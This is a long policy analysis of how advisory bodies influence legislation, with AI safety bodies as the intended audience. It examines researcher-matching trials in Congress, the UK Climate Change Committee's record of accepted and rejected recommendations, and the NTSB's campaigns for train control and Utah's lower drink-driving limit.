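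Congressional staff seem to want this kind of help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that in an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence.

During the trial's first six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and coders found research language in 108 of them. Crowley and colleagues report that 23% more of the offices with researchers' help introduced at least one bill with research language, and about 21% fewer introduced bills without it. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind, and they had not differed in the six months before the trial.

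*Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence* (Scott, 2024) describes the result as 23% more bills, but the trial compared how many offices wrote any bills with research language, so an office that wrote five counted the same as an office that wrote one.

The 23% effect also comes down to a small number of offices. Across both groups, 65% of offices introduced at least one bill with research language. If the groups were the same size and 23% is a relative increase, the rates were about 58% without help and 72% with it, a gap of six or seven offices. If the figure means 23 percentage points, the rates were about 54% and 77%, a gap of eleven offices. Crowley and Scott call the difference statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.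 That fits the eleven-office gap better, because the standard error is about 10 points with groups this small. On either reading, the headline figure would have changed if a few offices had behaved differently.

The participating offices were also willing to discuss child and family policy with researchers, and the service offered help with work the offices had already chosen. Offices might be less receptive to researchers who raise a subject of their own, as AI safety bodies often must.

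In the second half of the trial, which involved 226 researchers, those who received only standard training materials did less policy work as the year went on, while those in the service kept it up. Part of the service's value may therefore be that it keeps experts engaged with Congress.

### Whether research words mean that evidence shaped the bill

The coders counted a bill as containing research language if it cited a study, reported statistics or called for new research. The sponsor of the lorry-brake bill might read the crash tests and lower the weight threshold from 12 tonnes to 3.5, or he might keep the 12 tonnes he always wanted and add a clause telling the transport department to study the matter. Both versions would contain research language, but evidence would have changed the rule only in the first.

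The trial is still useful evidence about the text of bills, which the cosponsorship experiments did not try to change. A lottery decided which offices got help, so the help probably caused the extra research language. The researchers may have written some of that language themselves, since offices could ask them to draft or review text. This counts as influence on a bill, though it may have been limited to the preamble.

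The survey of congressional staff suggests the effect may have been shallow. Offices that had researchers' help rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for directly making policy decisions. This resembles what Weiss called enlightenment. This kind of influence might eventually change policy, but six months is too short to tell.

The help also didn't make offices value research less as a way to defend positions they already held. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, studied congressional staff and the scientists who work alongside them on one-year fellowships. They found that Congress most often uses science to support established positions, as Weiss had described among politicians. In an office that works this way, a researcher's visit might improve a bill's references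 without changing its provisions.

Crowley and Scott point out that bills with research language get further. Over 30 years, federal behavioural health bills that explicitly cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. Juvenile justice bills that named a type of study, such as a randomised trial, were 65% more likely to get out of committee. These figures don't show that adding research language helps a bill pass, because a long bill drafted by experienced committee staff for a powerful sponsor has more room for such language and would be more likely to pass even without it. The trial measured only which bills offices introduced, and most bills go no further.

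A better test would be to remove the citations from the bills and ask specialists how well each bill's provisions fit the evidence, without telling them which offices had received help. If the helped offices' bills scored higher, it would be much more plausible that evidence had shaped them.

### A year of emails during the pandemic

Personal matching takes a lot of staff time, so the Penn State group also built SCOPE, a service that needs less of it. Researchers write a one- or two-page fact sheet on a topic that legislators are currently asking about, and the service emails it in the researcher's name so replies go to the researcher. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested SCOPE on state legislators on health committees. From spring 2020 to March 2021, 3,034 legislators and their staff received up to 75 emails, one or two a week. Another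 1,016 legislators received none.

Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' social media posts for phrases such as "evidence-based" and "data shows". Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. They used technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, in 67% more posts, and research concepts such as risk factors in 28% more.

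The emails discussed some of the same concepts, so legislators may partly have been repeating words they had just read. A keyword search also can't show whether a post used a statistic correctly or whether the legislator changed position. The result does suggest that someone in these offices read the emails, which a safety body can't take for granted.

Legislators who got the emails wrote 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. Scott suggests they may have felt less need for new studies because they already had evidence. That is plausible, but the congressional trial counted calls for new research as a sign that an office was using evidence. If such calls can mean either that a legislator respects research or that they haven't seen enough of it, counting research words is a poor way to measure influence.

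In SCOPE, each emailed fact sheet led on average to about two substantial contacts between its author and a legislator or aide, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. The service sent more than 65 fact sheets in a year to a mailing list of thousands, so the total was perhaps 130 contacts. This could still be worthwhile for a small safety body, since one invitation to testify might justify a year of emails, but it would have to plan for nearly all recipients ignoring each email.

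### AI as a familiar and more partisan subject

The experiment on AI is dated because its emails were sent about a year before ChatGPT's release, when state legislatures had far fewer AI bills. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, count nearly 150 state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 1,136 in 2025 alone, of which 136 became law. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who studied votes on 181 state AI bills, says in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy* that his own study is already dated because it ended in 2022.

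Schiff and Schiff found that legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed an AI law. There are fewer such states today, which is one reason to expect a weaker response now. In 2021 an email about AI may have been the only one an office received that month, whereas now it competes with messages from companies, campaign groups and constituents. But an aide who has to prepare a legislator for a vote on AI next week has a much better reason to open such an email. The relative advantage of a story or a fact sheet could have grown or shrunk.

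The equal response to ethical and economic framing is probably the least safe result to apply today. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed the 129 legislators who answered the follow-up invitation between December 2021 and early 2022, so the survey reflects opinion from the period of the emails, not current opinion. Of these legislators, 73% thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Overall, 65% wanted to start regulating at once, with no significant difference between the parties. This fits the finding that ethical emails did equally well with both. However, the sample had only about 42 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a 15-point gap between the parties could have gone undetected.

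The parties were already far apart on specific questions. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation and 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. Among Republicans, the figures were 38% and 18%. Yet emails with an ethical framing, which included the story of a wrongful arrest by police, had drawn equal engagement from both parties. So even in 2021, equal attention didn't mean that legislators agreed about what to do.

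Jacobson and colleagues also traced how four AI laws passed, including an Idaho law that lost a safety requirement along the way. In 2019 a Republican representative proposed that software for predicting which defendants are safe to release before trial must be shown to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so the sponsor shifted his argument to transparency and dropped the bias requirement. The bill then passed unanimously, requiring only that the software be open to public inspection. The outsider with the clearest influence on the text was the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, who was central to drafting and amending it. The software threatened those companies' business, which depends on courts requiring bail.

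Academics may have helped a technology bill win Republican votes in Colorado. In 2021, the state's legislature passed a law on AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote. At the hearings, ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for major changes, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and it passed with some Republican votes. But only two witnesses opposed the second bill, and one was from an AI company with little lobbying experience. The weaker opposition could explain the Republican votes as well as the academics' support could.

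Jacobson and colleagues think agreement between the parties has since become harder to find. AI companies coordinate their lobbying more, AI has become tied to issues that already divide the parties, and proposals have moved from disclosure towards stronger rules. In the survey, both parties ranked academics second among the groups to listen to on AI's social and ethical effects. Scott warns that researchers can lose this kind of trust if legislators see their outreach as partisan. That risk is greater for a safety body now than in 2021, because supporting almost any strong AI bill may look like taking a side.

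## The UK Climate Change Committee: a statutory adviser's record

Britain's Climate Change Committee has published advice since 2008, and ministers must respond to it. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of its recommendations with the government's replies, which is possible for hardly any other safety body. This record is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments on legislators, because it covers only one committee and nothing was randomly assigned. But it covers real policy over a much longer period, whereas the experiments lasted months and most of them counted signatures, clicks or tweets.

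Governments have adopted almost all of the Climate Change Committee's headline emissions targets but accepted fewer than a quarter of its detailed recommendations. The main unanswered question is why these rates differ so much.

### The duty to respond

Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, a minister must take the Committee's advice into account before setting a carbon budget, and must publish reasons for choosing a level other than the one it recommends. The Committee's yearly progress reports carry less weight because ministers only have to reply to them. Part 2 of the Act, *The Committee on Climate Change*, lets ministers move the deadline for replying by order. *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) gave them an extra 16 days.

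Parliament argued at length about giving the Committee more power. Dudley (2023), in *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020*, counts at least 134 references to the question in the House of Lords and 75 in the Commons. One select committee wanted ministers to have a legal duty to accept the advice. The government refused because such a duty would have handed policy to an unelected body. John Gummer, a Conservative MP who later chaired the Committee for 11 years, complained that ministers would not listen to a committee that was "merely advisory".

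The original bill required a response to each progress report, and the Lords tightened this duty with an amendment requiring a response to the points each report raised. A minister can answer a long report with a few paragraphs, but that is harder with a list of recommendations. The change also made it easier for researchers to match advice with replies. Another amendment, later withdrawn, would have made the Committee delete any advice the minister would not accept. The acceptance rate would then have been close to 100% and of no use to researchers.

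The Committee otherwise relies on embarrassing the government and on the risk that campaign groups will take ministers to court for missing their legal targets. Britain's AI institute has no such statute, so ministers have no similar duty to respond to it.

### Who cites the Committee in Parliament

Averchenkova and colleagues studied mentions of the Committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. An earlier report on the same data, *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018), records 856 mentions by members of the two houses. From 2010 to 2017, members mentioned the Committee almost five times as often as the UN's climate science panel.

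Labour, which was in opposition for most of the period, made 287 of the 484 mentions in the Commons. The Conservatives made 118, about half as many as their number of seats would suggest. No prime minister had mentioned the Committee. Its chair, Gummer, by then in the Lords as Lord Deben, made about 50 of the 856 total mentions, so the total slightly overstates how much attention the Committee got from others.

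The researchers also coded how speakers used their references to the Committee. In the debates on carbon budgets, every speaker who cited it while calling for action wanted more ambition. About two-thirds of the references that took a position on the government were critical of the government. In the flooding debates of 2014 to 2016, all such references were critical. The government eventually spent more on flood defences, but two winters of severe floods could explain that at least as well as speeches quoting the Committee.

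Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the Committee was mainly a "knowledge broker", which supplied information that politicians trusted, and at times a policy entrepreneur. They also find that politicians seldom cited it merely to justify decisions already made, but this finding is limited because opposition parties have no government decisions to justify. A Labour MP who quoted the Committee to support tighter targets they already wanted was also using expertise to defend a settled position. Politicians' citations of the Committee are good evidence that they trusted it, but weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

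One of the three researchers, Sam Fankhauser, sat on the Committee from 2008 to 2016, as he acknowledges in his commentary for the Grantham Research Institute. His membership hardly affects a count of mentions, but it is a reason to treat the more favourable interpretations with some caution.

### What happened to 700 recommendations

Government replies are a more direct measure. In *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026) found replies to 592 of the 700 recommendations in the Committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020. They coded each reply as accepting, rejecting or non-committal. The recommendations covered both mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation (preparing for a warmer climate).

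| Type of recommendation | Replies | Accepted | Non-committal | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | 484 | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| Adaptation | 108 | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| All | 592 | 23% | 30% | 47% |

The government therefore accepted about 136 recommendations. Counting the 108 that got no reply lowers the acceptance rate from 23% to about 19%. It accepted even fewer in full, though summaries of the study differ on the number. The Tyndall Centre gives 2% of all the recommendations, which would be about a dozen. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing by three of the study's four researchers, gives 2% of those accepted, which would be about three.

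Dudley and colleagues then used a regression to test whether six characteristics of a recommendation predicted the reply: its addressee, its sector, the type of action, any quantitative target, how far it challenged existing policy, and whether it repeated earlier advice. Mitigation recommendations that covered several sectors were over four times more likely to be accepted than those about a single sector. For adaptation, only repetition predicted acceptance, with repeated recommendations nearly five times more likely to be accepted. Regressions of this kind often compare odds, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If the government accepted 15% of single-sector recommendations, four times the odds would mean accepting about 41% of multi-sector ones, not 60%.

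Repetition could predict acceptance without causing it, although CAST recommends persistence to other advisory bodies. If the government accepts a recommendation and then does nothing, the Committee will probably repeat it, and the government may well accept it again. Repetition also did not predict acceptance of mitigation recommendations. Six of the Committee's reports between 2009 and 2019 called for policies to replace fossil-fuel boilers in homes, and the government consistently rejected the idea.

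The Tyndall Centre adds that accepted recommendations tended to be short and clear, with a named addressee and a single action. This advice is sensible, but its statistical support is weaker. Length was not one of the six characteristics. In Dudley's thesis, adaptation recommendations that asked for several actions seemed to be rejected more often, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Her interviews make the link more believable, since an official explained that the government could reject a whole recommendation because of one part.

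The government was twice as likely to reject mitigation advice addressed to a department that did not sponsor the Committee as advice addressed to a sponsoring department or to no particular department. Addressing advice to a non-sponsoring department may therefore be worse than not naming a department.

Recommendations with numbers or deadlines were also less likely to be accepted. Several interviewees told Dudley that refusing a target was easier than accepting it and then missing it in public. An advisory body could raise its acceptance rate by leaving the numbers out, but holding ministers to their promises would then be harder. The Committee seems to have done the opposite. In *Advising national climate policy makers*, Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni (2022) found that over time its recommendations referred more often to specific targets and it became more willing to challenge existing policy.

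### Accepted targets and rejected measures

The Committee's advice on headline targets has fared much better. The first five rows below come from Averchenkova and colleagues' 2018 report, and the last comes from Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) and Miliband's ministerial statement to Parliament (2026). All cuts are relative to 1990.

| Decision | The Committee's advice | Outcome |
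|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Cut emissions by at least 80% by 2050 | Adopted |
| 2009 | Set three budgets leading to a 34% cut by 2020 | Adopted |
| 2011 | Set a fourth budget equal to a 50% cut by 2025, and tighten earlier budgets | Fourth budget adopted, subject to review; earlier budgets unchanged |
| 2014 | Keep the fourth budget | Kept |
| 2016 | Set a fifth budget equal to a 57% cut by 2030, including international shipping | 57% adopted, without shipping |
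| 2026 | Set a seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, equal to a cut of about 87% | Adopted |

The law explains part of the difference. Ministers must set each carbon budget by a fixed date and explain any departure from the Committee's figure, but they have no such obligation to adopt a heating policy. Parliament also sets budgets about 12 years before they begin, so most of the cost falls on later governments. According to Sasse's *Parliament needs a dedicated net-zero committee*, Britain committed itself in 2019 to net zero emissions by 2050 after a 90-minute debate.

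A specific measure costs someone money much sooner. Dudley interviewed 36 people, including government officials and people from the Committee, about what happened to its advice. Before the government replied to a Committee report, it sent a draft to its departments, and any of them could object to a change in policy. The Treasury resisted new spending. The housing department had other priorities, and people from the Committee struggled even to get meetings there. Ministers had promised in 2006 that all new homes would be zero-carbon from 2016, and the Committee urged them in 2014 and 2015 to keep to the plan. The chancellor dropped it in 2015, which one interviewee attributed to developers' complaints about cost.

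Politicians often cite the Committee even though the government rejects much of its advice. Most of the citations come from the opposition, which has no power to accept recommendations, and an opposition MP has most reason to quote the Committee when ministers have ignored it. A high count of mentions may therefore partly reflect how much advice the government has turned down.

### Acceptance, implementation and cause

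Dudley and colleagues did not check whether the government carried out the recommendations it had accepted. The government's own assessments can be generous. In October 2023 it said it was "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the Committee's priority recommendations, as reported in edie's *Government rubbishes CCC’s recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. Most of this action was existing commitments, which the new recommendations cannot have caused. Four months earlier, the Committee had found credible plans for only a quarter of the emissions cuts the law required. The 85% is not directly comparable with Dudley's 23%, because it covers a later year and only priority recommendations, but self-assessment may also have raised the figure.

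Even a statute does not guarantee implementation. After the floods of 2007, an official review proposed requiring developers to install drainage that slows rainwater, and Parliament put this requirement into an Act in 2010. The government did not bring that part of the Act into force, despite requests from the Committee in 2014, 2019 and 2020.

The government's acceptance of the Committee's advice is also poor evidence that the advice caused the policy. Averchenkova and colleagues call the Committee "instrumental" in the 2013 reform of the electricity market, because it made the case for reform in 2009 and kept making it until the reform passed. But one official told Dudley it would be an "overreach" to say the Committee was instrumental in the reform's design. Another said the government would have reformed the market anyway, because the energy regulator and National Grid also wanted it.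 Officials may prefer to credit themselves, but an interviewee from the Committee also described the Committee as one influence among several.

The Committee's advice to ban new petrol and diesel cars by the early 2030s is a similar case. The government accepted it, but an interviewee from the Committee thought the government would have refused if the car industry had been hostile. The advice may still have mattered in both cases, because ministers may have needed both a respected body to argue for the policy and an industry willing to accept it. Counting accepted recommendations doesn't show how much each contributed.

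Counting rejections can understate the Committee's influence, because the government may adopt advice years after rejecting it. The government left international shipping out of the fifth carbon budget in 2016, and a study ending in 2020 would record this as a failure. In June 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons that carbon budgets would formally include Britain's share of international aviation and shipping emissions from the sixth budget onwards. Other pressures may have contributed over those ten years. But Dudley's interviews suggest that the Committee's advice often works slowly, by changing how officials think about a problem. Coding the government's yearly replies would mostly miss this effect.

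### The Committee as a political target

More recent research finds less agreement about the Committee itself. Averchenkova, Machani and Pabreja (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, studied parliamentary debates on net zero from March 2023 to March 2025. Opposition members still used the Committee's work to demand more action. Government members mostly used it to support investment in fossil fuels and justify policy reversals. The earlier finding that governments rarely used the Committee as a justification does not seem to hold for this period. Averchenkova and Machani (2026), in a related study of 2019 to 2025 in the same publication, draw on more than 1,700 parliamentary contributions, so the Committee remains prominent.

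Critics think the Committee has too much influence. *Hot Air*, published by the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, calls it an "activist committee" that has expanded its remit and become a political actor. The paper also alleges conflicts of interest and objects that the Committee refused to disclose the calculations behind its cost figures for net zero. The last complaint is serious because the Committee has no power except its credibility, so it should show how it reached its figures.

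The charge of activism is harder to settle. The Act requires the Committee to report on progress, which it can hardly do without judging the policies meant to achieve that progress. However, the government said in 2007 that the Committee should not offer unsolicited advice on individual policies. A Liberal Democrat peer also warned that major policy recommendations would politicise the Committee, which went on to make 700 recommendations in 12 years.

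The Conservatives now want to abolish the Committee. Their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act, and in a brief the party calls the Committee "unaccountable" and complains about the constant threat of court cases (Conservative Party, 2025). The party once wanted the Committee to be stronger. According to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does and does not mean*, its former leader David Cameron campaigned for independent experts to set the targets instead of ministers.

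The Act has survived so far. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 329 votes to 93 on 24 June 2026. Holder's *'A decisive moment'* (2026) reports that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens voted for it, and the Conservatives and Reform UK voted against. The day before, the Lords had passed, by a single vote, a motion regretting the order, but the motion did not block the order.

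In September the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose a bill abolishing both the Act and the Committee. The Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings writes in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that the party dropped the plan the night before, possibly only because Bowie had just joined the shadow cabinet and the procedure is meant for backbenchers. LondonLovesBusiness' *‘A bunch of waffling delegates’* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, recommitted Britain to net zero at the UN climate summit in November, while Reform promised to scrap the policy. The Committee is therefore probably safe under this government, but a new government could abolish it.

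A more immediate test concerns electric cars. Manufacturers must sell a rising share of them each year, reaching 80% in 2030, and the industry has lobbied to cut that figure to as little as 50%. Primary Ignition's *CCC tells Transport Secretary that weakening the ZEV mandate would likely breach* (2026) describes the Committee's November letter to the transport secretary. The Committee warned that a weaker rule would probably cause Britain to miss its legal climate targets and would raise fuel use by 15 million barrels of oil a year by 2030. The government replied that it still intended to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030, which leaves open whether it will lower the yearly targets. It has promised to complete its review by early 2027. If Dudley's interviewees are right about the importance of industry support, the Committee is less likely to succeed than it was over the original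 ban.

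## The US National Transportation Safety Board: train control and drink-driving limits

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) usually gives its advice after an accident, whereas the Climate Change Committee works to a statutory timetable. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It has made more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. The Board is small, and for 2026 it asked Congress for $145 million and 445 staff (NTSB, 2025). It cannot regulate, so it also campaigns.

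Two of the National Transportation Safety Board's campaigns needed legislators to act. Its campaign for a system that stops trains automatically took 38 years to produce a federal law, which passed about a month after a crash that killed 25 people. Its campaign for a lower drink-driving limit succeeded in Utah within four years, but no other state has followed in the nine years since.

### The acceptance rate and the Most Wanted List

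The Board's acceptance rate, about 82% of closed recommendations, hardly changes from year to year. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives figures between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008, and in 2019 the NTSB still put the rate above 80%. A rate this steady is probably cumulative since 1967, in which case one bad year would barely affect it.

The rate also misses many refusals, because a refusal doesn't count until the Board closes the recommendation. In 2025 the Board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. But NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists another 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard that were still open at the end of the year, with responses the Board considered unacceptable. A single regulator's record can be much worse. According to *Investigative report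 examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), a journalism centre found that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

Many of the accepted recommendations are also cheap. After a seaplane crash in 2022 killed all ten people aboard, the manufacturer agreed to tell mechanics to replace a small lock ring whenever they repaired a certain part. This change was useful but did not require legislation.

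For harder cases, the Board published a Most Wanted List of priorities from 1990 until it retired the list at the end of 2023 (NTSB, 2023). Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the list had worked well before social media but the Board could now campaign more nimbly without it. The Board still lobbies in person, and in 2025 it gave testimony or other support to state legislative committees 19 times.

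### Train control from 1969 to 2020

Positive train control uses GPS, trackside radio and onboard computers to follow each train. If the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast, the system applies the brakes. The dates below come mainly from the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents* and the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*.

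| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1969 | Two passenger trains collide near Darien, Connecticut, after one fails to wait for the other |
| 1970 | The Board recommends that the Federal Railroad Administration consider automatic control where passenger trains have to pass each other |
| 1990 | The Board starts its Most Wanted List, which includes train control by the late 1990s |
| After the 2006 elections | The House passes a bill requiring train control, which stalls in the Senate |
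| 12 September 2008 | A commuter train hits a freight train at Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and 25 people die |
| October 2008 | The Rail Safety Improvement Act requires train control by the end of 2015 |
| 2015 | Most railroads are going to miss the deadline, and Congress extends it to 2018, with more time for some |
| 31 December 2020 | The railroads complete the system |

The main objection to train control was its cost, which the industry puts at about $14 billion. In the mid-1990s the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would prevent roughly seven deaths a year. By January 2021 the Board had investigated 154 accidents, spanning about half a century, that the system would have prevented. These accidents killed 305 people, or about six a year.

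The US government values a life at just under $10 million when it assesses regulations, so spending $14 billion would have to save about 1,400 lives. At seven lives a year, that would take 200 years. This rough estimate leaves out injuries, damage and any savings from running trains more efficiently, but those would have to be very large for the benefits to match the cost. Federal rules required a regulation's benefits to exceed its cost, and the Administration decided it could not order the railroads to act, which left only Congress able to do so. The Board was free to keep asking because, as it acknowledges, it does no formal studies of what its recommendations would cost or achieve.

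Mike Rush, of the railroad industry's main lobby group, told the Los Angeles Times that the freight companies never opposed train control, only a government order to buy it. Commuter lines said the system would push up fares, and government economists warned in the 1990s that if passengers switched to driving, more people might die on the roads than the system saved on the railways. Opponents also wanted to spend the money on removing level crossings, the most common cause of fatal rail accidents. Sarah Feinberg, who later ran the Federal Railroad Administration, did not believe the industry would have spent it that way.

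### Why Congress acted in 2008

The Board had been asking for much the same thing since 1970, so its persistence can't explain when Congress acted, but it does help to explain what Congress chose to require. Congress relied on older work, because the Board did not adopt its final report on Chatsworth until January 2010, more than a year after the law passed. Amtrak and the freight railroad BNSF had run trials, and by 1994 a committee of government, labour and industry experts was working on the details. In the late 1990s prospects looked so poor that the Board nearly dropped train control from its Most Wanted List, but one of its officials, Robert Lauby, argued for keeping it. Some of the regulator's own staff had also been pressing for the same system since the early 1990s, so it is hard to say how much of this preparation would have happened without the Board.

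The timing of the law is strong evidence that the crash mattered. Rush says that proposals for a mandate "weren't going anywhere" in 2008 and that Chatsworth changed everything. As an industry lobbyist, he may prefer blaming a tragedy to admitting he was losing the argument, but his account fits the dates. The cause was also easy to understand. The driver had been texting and ran through a red signal, which is the kind of mistake the system corrects.

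However, Congress had not required train control after a similar crash 12 years earlier. In February 1996 a commuter train and an Amtrak train collided at Silver Spring, Maryland, just outside Washington, killing eleven people on the commuter train. The Board recommended train control on that line and finally closed the recommendation in 2021 (NTSB, 2021).

The railroads' finances and control of the House had both changed by 2008. In 1970 the railroads were close to collapse and could not have afforded a multibillion-dollar project. By the early 2000s they had merged and shed unprofitable lines, and they were about to enter one of the most profitable periods in their history. Democrats won control of the House in 2006, and the House then passed the bill requiring train control.

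That bill is the best evidence that the Chatsworth crash was not the law's only cause, because a majority of the House had voted for a mandate before the crash. But it doesn't show that a mandate would have become law anyway, because industry opposition had stopped the bill in the Senate. Most plausibly, party control and better finances got the mandate through the House, and the crash then made it too embarrassing for the Senate to keep blocking it. Rush thinks the railroads would have built the system without the crash, only more slowly, so the law may have brought it forward by some years.

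After the law passed, the detailed rules took four years to settle, including a court case. BNSF alone had to put up about 6,000 trackside towers and fit computers to 5,000 locomotives, and every railroad's equipment had to work on every other's track. Some companies installed the equipment early, while others lobbied for delay. In the Los Angeles Times' *Off track on safer trains*, Board member Robert Sumwalt complained in 2013 that asking for an extension had become a cottage industry in Washington.

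In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph, and eight people died. Amtrak had been within weeks of installing train control on that track. Feinberg refused to ask Congress for an extension on the railroads' behalf, so legislators who wanted one had to take responsibility for it themselves. They gave the railroads up to five more years but kept the requirement, which Congress had passed after an earlier crash. The Philadelphia crash may have helped preserve it.

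### Utah lowers its drink-driving limit

In May 2013 the Board recommended that all 50 states lower the legal blood-alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08% to 0.05%, measured in grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. A Washington state health official said an average man would need about four drinks in two hours on an empty stomach to exceed 0.05%. *Evaluation of Utah’s .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) cites research estimating that a driver's crash risk is 38% higher than a sober driver's at 0.05% and 169% higher at 0.08%.

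Utah's law seems to have begun with a legislator looking for an idea rather than with a crash. In January 2016 Representative Norman Thurston asked the Utah Highway Patrol about its main problems because he wanted a measure supported by good data. The local motoring club suggested he contact the Board. He later told a committee that he had chosen drink-driving after seeing the Board's research.

Bella Dinh-Zarr, then the Board's vice-chair, travelled to Utah twice to testify. She said that a lower drink-driving limit would cut fatal crashes by 11% nationwide and save about 1,800 lives a year. When a sceptical senator asked how sure she was, she said the 11% came from other countries and was a projection, even "a hope", because no American state had tried it. When the same senator pointed out that the Board had not convinced a single state in four years, she replied that some of its recommendations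 take ten years.

Restaurants, the drinks industry, defence lawyers and the Speaker of the House opposed the bill. It passed the House by 48 votes to 26 and the Senate by 17 to 12, and the governor signed it in March 2017. It took effect on 30 December 2018.

This is stronger evidence of the Board's influence than there is for train control, because the sponsor himself traced his bill to the Board's work. It is still hard to know whether the testimony changed any votes. Utah was also an unusually easy place to start. It already had one of the lowest drink-driving rates in the country, and Associated Press' *Study* (2022) notes that the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are taught not to drink, heavily influences the state's politics. Legislators insisted that the law was about safety and not religion.

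### How well the law worked

In the federal evaluation, Thomas and colleagues compared 2019, the law's first full year, with 2016, the last full year before it passed.

| Change from 2016 to 2019 | Utah | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes per mile driven | −19.8% | −5.6% |
| Deaths per mile driven | −18.3% | −5.9% |

The harms opponents predicted did not appear. Alcohol sales and tourism kept growing, and police made slightly fewer alcohol arrests under the main drink-driving limit in 2019 than in 2016. In a state survey, 22% of drinkers said they had changed their behaviour, most often by arranging a way home.

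The safety figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Utah had 259 fatal crashes in 2016 and 225 in 2019. With numbers this small, a rough calculation puts the gap between Utah and the rest of the country just within what chance could produce. The starting year was also a bad one. Utah had between 200 and 224 fatal crashes each year from 2010 to 2014, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal, although people were driving more by 2019.

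Thomas and colleagues also estimated that in the law's first year Utah had about 22 fewer crashes of all kinds per 100 million miles than predicted from past trends. But before the law passed, police were recording alcohol in only about three crashes per 100 million miles. Even if police missed most crashes involving alcohol, a drink-driving law can hardly explain a drop that large, so either something else was making the roads safer or the prediction was too high.

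The best evidence for the law comes from a newer study, *Utah's Move from 0.08 to 0.05 BAC Per Se Policy* (Li, Fell and colleagues, 2026), which compared Utah's counties with those of six neighbouring states. Alcohol-related deaths fell significantly more in Utah but other road deaths did not, as one would expect if the law had worked. James Fell also co-wrote the 11% estimate that the Board relies on, so the study is not an entirely independent check. In October 2026 a study by an insurers' research institute also linked the law to fewer alcohol-related crashes.

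Other findings on the 0.05% limit are less encouraging. SlashGear's *This State Dropped The DUI Limit To 0.05%* describes a 2024 study in which crashes reported to the police fell after the change but insurance claims did not fall in the same way. KSL's *Utah has the strictest DUI law in the country* reports that 2022, well after the law took effect, was the worst of 12 years for alcohol-related deaths, though dangerous driving had increased across the country during the pandemic. Scotland's switch to the same limit did not reduce drink-driving crashes, according to Streetsblog USA (2022). The law probably saved some lives in Utah, but these findings could give legislators elsewhere a reason to doubt it.

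### Why other states have not followed

Thurston told senators that Utah would probably not be the first state to act, because Hawaii and Washington were close to doing so. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah's tough new DUI law could save 1,500 lives each year*, Dinh-Zarr said Utah should go first and make it easier for other states to follow. In February 2022 the NTSB (2022) hoped that the federal evaluation would persuade other states. Four months later the NTSB (2022) condemned "a decade of inaction". *One U.S. State Made a Small Change to Its Drunk-Driving Law* (Furlong, 2026) reported that Utah was still the only state with the lower limit at the end of October 2026. A failed 2018 bill would have delayed Utah's law until three other states had passed one, a condition that had still not been met.

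Washington has come closest. KNKX's *Lower drunk driving limit approved by WA Senate* (2026) reports that the state Senate voted 26 to 23 in January to lower the limit to 0.05%. The bill's sponsor, a former state trooper, had sought the change for years. A month later the bill died in a House committee whose chair supported it but could not find enough votes among his fellow Democrats.

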